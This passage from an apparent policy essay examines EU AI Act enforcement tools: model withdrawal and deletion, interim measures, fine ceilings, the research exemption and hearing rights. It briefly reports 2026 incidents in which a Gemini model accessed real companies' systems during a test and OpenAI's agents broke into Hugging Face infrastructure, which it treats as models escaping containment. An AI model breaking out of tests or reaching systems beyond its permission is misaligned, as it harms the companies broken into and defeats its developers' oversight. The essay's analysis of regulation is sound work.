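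Withdrawal stops a system from reaching new customers, while recall takes it out of use for those who already have it. A company that runs a model on its own servers can do both by switching off access, but nobody can recall a model whose weights are already on thousands of other computers.

Italy's experience provides some evidence of how a sudden ban affects users. In spring 2023 OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks after the data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky first estimated that the output of Italian programmers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, halved for two working days and then recovered. Their later study of a larger group found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more. The disruption may have been small because ChatGPT was only a few months old and people could get around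 the block. A ban would disrupt users more now that companies have built their own products on these models.

For general-purpose models, the Commission's powers are in *Article 93*, as published by the European Commission. It may request that a provider:

- take measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and local representatives
- reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern"
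- restrict, withdraw or recall the model

The word "request" is misleading because a provider that refuses can be fined. The first power does not mention Article 55, which contains the safety and security duties for the most advanced models. If a provider's security is poor, the Commission may therefore have to either evaluate the model before demanding improvements or demand a restriction, which may be more than the problem requires. Binding commitments could fill the gap, but under Article 93 only providers of models with systemic risk can offer them.

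### Deleting a model

A fine alone lets a company keep a model trained on data it had no right to use. In several settlements, the FTC has therefore required companies to delete such models. In 2021 it required Everalbum, which made a photo storage app, to delete facial recognition models developed with users' photos. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had misled users about facial recognition and had kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to pay $1.5 million and destroy algorithms derived from data that its Kurbo app had illegally collected from children. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to delete images and the algorithms built with them, after its cameras had wrongly identified customers as shoplifters.

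All these companies settled, so the cases are weak evidence of what a court would order against a company that contested the case. None of the cases involved a large general-purpose model.

European authorities have similar powers. The European Data Protection Board said in 2024 that data protection authorities could order a company to erase a model developed with unlawfully processed data. Under the general law on product inspections, market surveillance authorities can also order a company to destroy a product or make it inoperable.

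An authority that wants a model deleted must link the unlawful data to that model, and providing this link is one of the best uses of a training manifest. The cost of retraining depends on where in the chain the data entered. Retraining the benefits assistant on the 200,000 past decisions would take about 83 chip-hours, using the earlier estimate, or less than €200 at €2 an hour. Retraining the underlying model would take 6.25 million chip-hours and cost €12.5 million in computing alone, and every product built on it would have to wait or switch to another model. Deletion is therefore easier to justify for the software firm's version. For the underlying model, it makes sense only if the unlawful data was a substantial part of the training or the company knowingly used it.

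### Interim measures

Under Article 5(3) of its Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, the European Commission can order interim measures against a model provider before it opens proceedings, including keeping the model off the market. The case must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects. The Commission also needs a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning evidence that appears to show a breach before the company has responded.

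This rule applies only if the provider has committed a breach, however dangerous the model is. If a model turned out to help people make weapons even though its provider had followed every rule, the Commission would have to use Article 93, which does not require a breach.

A provider could also challenge the legal basis for interim measures. The power to order them is in a procedural regulation that the Commission wrote, and neither Article 93 nor Article 101 of the AI Act mentions it. Article 101, which covers fines, also does not list disobeying an interim order as a ground for one. The Commission could argue that an order to keep a model off the market counts as a restriction under Article 93, but it would be better for the AI Act to state the power directly.

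### What the fines add up to

Article 99 of the AI Act sets three ceilings for fines on companies that provide or use AI systems. The ceiling is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for banned practices and €15 million or 3% for most other breaches. According to Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XII*, it is €7.5 million or 1% for giving an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The higher figure applies to large companies and the lower to small ones. In July the European Parliament and the Council extended the lower figure to small mid-caps for the second and third ceilings. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million would now pay at most €3 million for most breaches, instead of €15 million.

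Under *Article 101*, as published by the European Commission, model providers that acted intentionally or negligently can face a single maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, a 3% fine is:

0.03 × €20 billion = €600 million

The AI Office can also impose daily penalties on companies whose systems it supervises, to make them obey an order, answer a demand or submit to an inspection. The cap is 5% of average daily turnover:

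0.05 × (€20 billion ÷ 365) ≈ €2.7 million a day

This cap is badly worded in Article 75c. Read literally, it might mean 5% of annual turnover per day, or €1 billion a day. Lawmakers almost certainly meant 5% of average daily turnover. On that reading, a company would have to refuse to comply for 219 days before the daily payments reached €600 million.

| Conduct | Maximum for a system under the AI Office | Maximum for a model provider |
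|---|---|---|
| Most breaches | €600 million | €600 million |
| Refusing a binding demand for information | €600 million, plus €2.7 million a day | €600 million |
| Giving misleading information | €200 million | €600 million |
| Breaking binding commitments | €600 million, plus €2.7 million a day | Unclear, but the Commission can reopen the case |

Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments in its rules for setting the amount of a penalty, but it gives the Commission power to impose only fines. A model provider that refuses access may therefore face no penalty that grows each day until it complies.

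American state penalties are much smaller. New York's RAISE Act caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million, which a company with annual revenue of $20 billion earns in about 26 minutes. A fine of that size would hardly affect the company's budget, though it may matter to its reputation.

### When lying costs less than refusing

For AI systems, misleading the AI Office is cheaper than refusing to answer a binding demand, by up to €400 million in the example. Article 75c specifically assigns misleading answers to the 1% ceiling. The Office might still argue that a false answer fails to comply with its decision and so warrants the 3% fine, but the company would probably have the better argument.

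Refusal is also obvious, while a lie may never come to light. Suppose honest records would expose a breach and lead to a fine of B. If the company lies and the authority finds out, it pays B plus a fine of L for lying. If p is the chance of being found out, lying costs less on average than telling the truth when:

p < B ÷ (B + L)

With B at €600 million and L at €200 million, a provider can expect to save money by lying whenever the chance of detection is below 75%. Raising L to €600 million, as Article 101 does for models, lowers that threshold to 50%. This assumes that the Commission can add the two fines together. If a single 3% cap covers everything in one decision, which the text does not clearly rule out, lying would not increase the fine for a provider already facing the maximum.

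These sums assume the maximum fine, but authorities rarely impose it, and they consider whether the company cooperated and acted on purpose. A company caught lying may also lose customers, and its managers may face criminal charges in some countries. Still, the gap for systems has no obvious purpose, and lawmakers should close it by raising the ceiling for misleading answers to 3%.

A higher maximum fine would not be enough if the authority seldom checks. With a 20% chance of detection, the fine would have to reach €2.4 billion, or 12% of turnover, for lying to cost more than honesty. Checking more records to raise the chance of detection is more realistic.

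The rules also give companies a reason to ignore the AI Office's "simple requests" for information about systems, because a company can be fined up to 1% of its annual turnover for a misleading reply but not for failing to reply. If the Office suspects that a company has something to hide, it should start with a binding decision.

### The first test: OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission's first major case under these powers concerns the breaches of summer 2026. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, reports that Commissioner Virkkunen confirmed the first information requests on 29 August. They went to more than 30 providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In September Google announced a breach of its own. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity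 test.

In October the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their breaches. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described this as the first enforcement test of the EU's AI rules. Stanciuc reports that the Commission wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any EU-based organisations. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, but the Commission had not announced any by 6 December.

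The Commission has plenty of time to finish any proceedings it opens. It can normally impose a fine within five years of the conduct ending. Each new request restarts that period, but the total cannot exceed ten years plus any time the case spends in court.

The break-in at Hugging Face took place in July, but the Commission could not fine model providers until 2 August, so OpenAI could argue that a fine for anything earlier would be retroactive. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that a failing continued after that date, such as a poor assessment of the risk that models would escape from tests.

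### The research exemption

The companies' strongest defence may be that the AI Act does not apply to the tests. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the rule on scope, which covers providers "placing on the market general-purpose AI models in the Union". Huxiu explains that the Act's definition of such a model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Article 2(8) also exempts research, testing and development before release. The main model in the attack on Hugging Face was an internal research model, so it seems to fit the exemption well.

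Others think the Act can still apply to such a model. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that companies cannot assume that keeping a model in-house puts it outside the Act. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, identifies four readings of the rule on scope that would cover models used only internally, though he finds the exemption for scientific research especially complex. The Act's preamble also supports this view, since it suggests that a model inside a company's own product counts as being on the market unless the company uses the model only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service and do not affect people's rights. A research model that writes the code for a public chatbot might therefore count, while one that is only tested probably would not.

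The Commission can also make an argument that does not depend on the research model. Article 55 requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from developing them, as well as from selling or using them. OpenAI and Anthropic both have such models on the market. If the same weak containment was used to test those models, the Commission can examine it under Article 55. The exemption for testing before release does not cover tests of a model already on sale.

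Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach, but that companies may not have to report future incidents. OpenAI did tell the AI Office about the breach. If Bastians and Herbosch are right, at least some of the Act's duties applied to this test, but they might not apply to a similar breach involving only unreleased models.

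The Commission's case therefore looks reasonable for the safeguards around released models but weak for the research model itself. This is a bad place to draw a legal line, because an unreleased model may be more capable than anything on sale and may run with fewer safeguards. The exemption is still worthwhile for universities and small firms, which should not need a compliance department to try out an idea. Lawmakers could keep it for them and apply the safety duties to very large models from the start of training. Huxiu notes that Illinois's frontier AI law already mentions development as well as deployment.

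### Hearings, courts and speed

Companies have good reasons to want a hearing before an authority acts. An authority can be wrong, as in the example of the chatbot with a 2% or 4% failure rate, and the company may be the only one who can explain why. Courts also overturn regulators' decisions. The European Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion in 2009 for abusing its market power, but the EU's General Court annulled the fine in 2022, and the Court of Justice upheld that judgment in 2024.

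The AI Act gives companies considerable protection. Before the Commission fines a model provider, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, model providers also have the procedural rights in the general law on product inspections. That law normally gives a company at least ten working days to respond before an authority imposes a measure, but in an emergency the authority can act first and hear the company afterwards.

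But Intel waited 15 years for a final answer, and people harmed by an AI system also need faster decisions. OpenAI's agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure over three days. If a chatbot handles 100 million sessions a day and gives dangerous advice in one out of 100,000, it gives that advice 21,000 times during a 21-day reply period. Even emergency procedures can be slow. In 2019 the Commission imposed its first interim measure in a competition case in 18 years, ordering the chipmaker Broadcom to suspend parts of some contracts. It issued the order almost four months after announcing its objections.

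A provider should get more review before a measure takes effect if the measure cannot be undone. A court can return a fine with interest, and a provider can switch a restricted function back on within minutes, so these measures can take effect before a full review. But a provider cannot recover a deleted model, so if it appeals against a deletion order, it should be allowed to keep one encrypted copy until the court decides, with an independent custodian holding the key.

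A temporary suspension is harder to classify, because customers may leave for good. An authority could limit the damage by ordering the suspension for two weeks and extending it only after a hearing. American federal judges can similarly issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but it normally lasts no more than 14 days unless the judge extends it. Article 5(3) sets no time limit for interim measures against a model. Adding one would give companies a prompt hearing while still letting the Commission act before it takes place.
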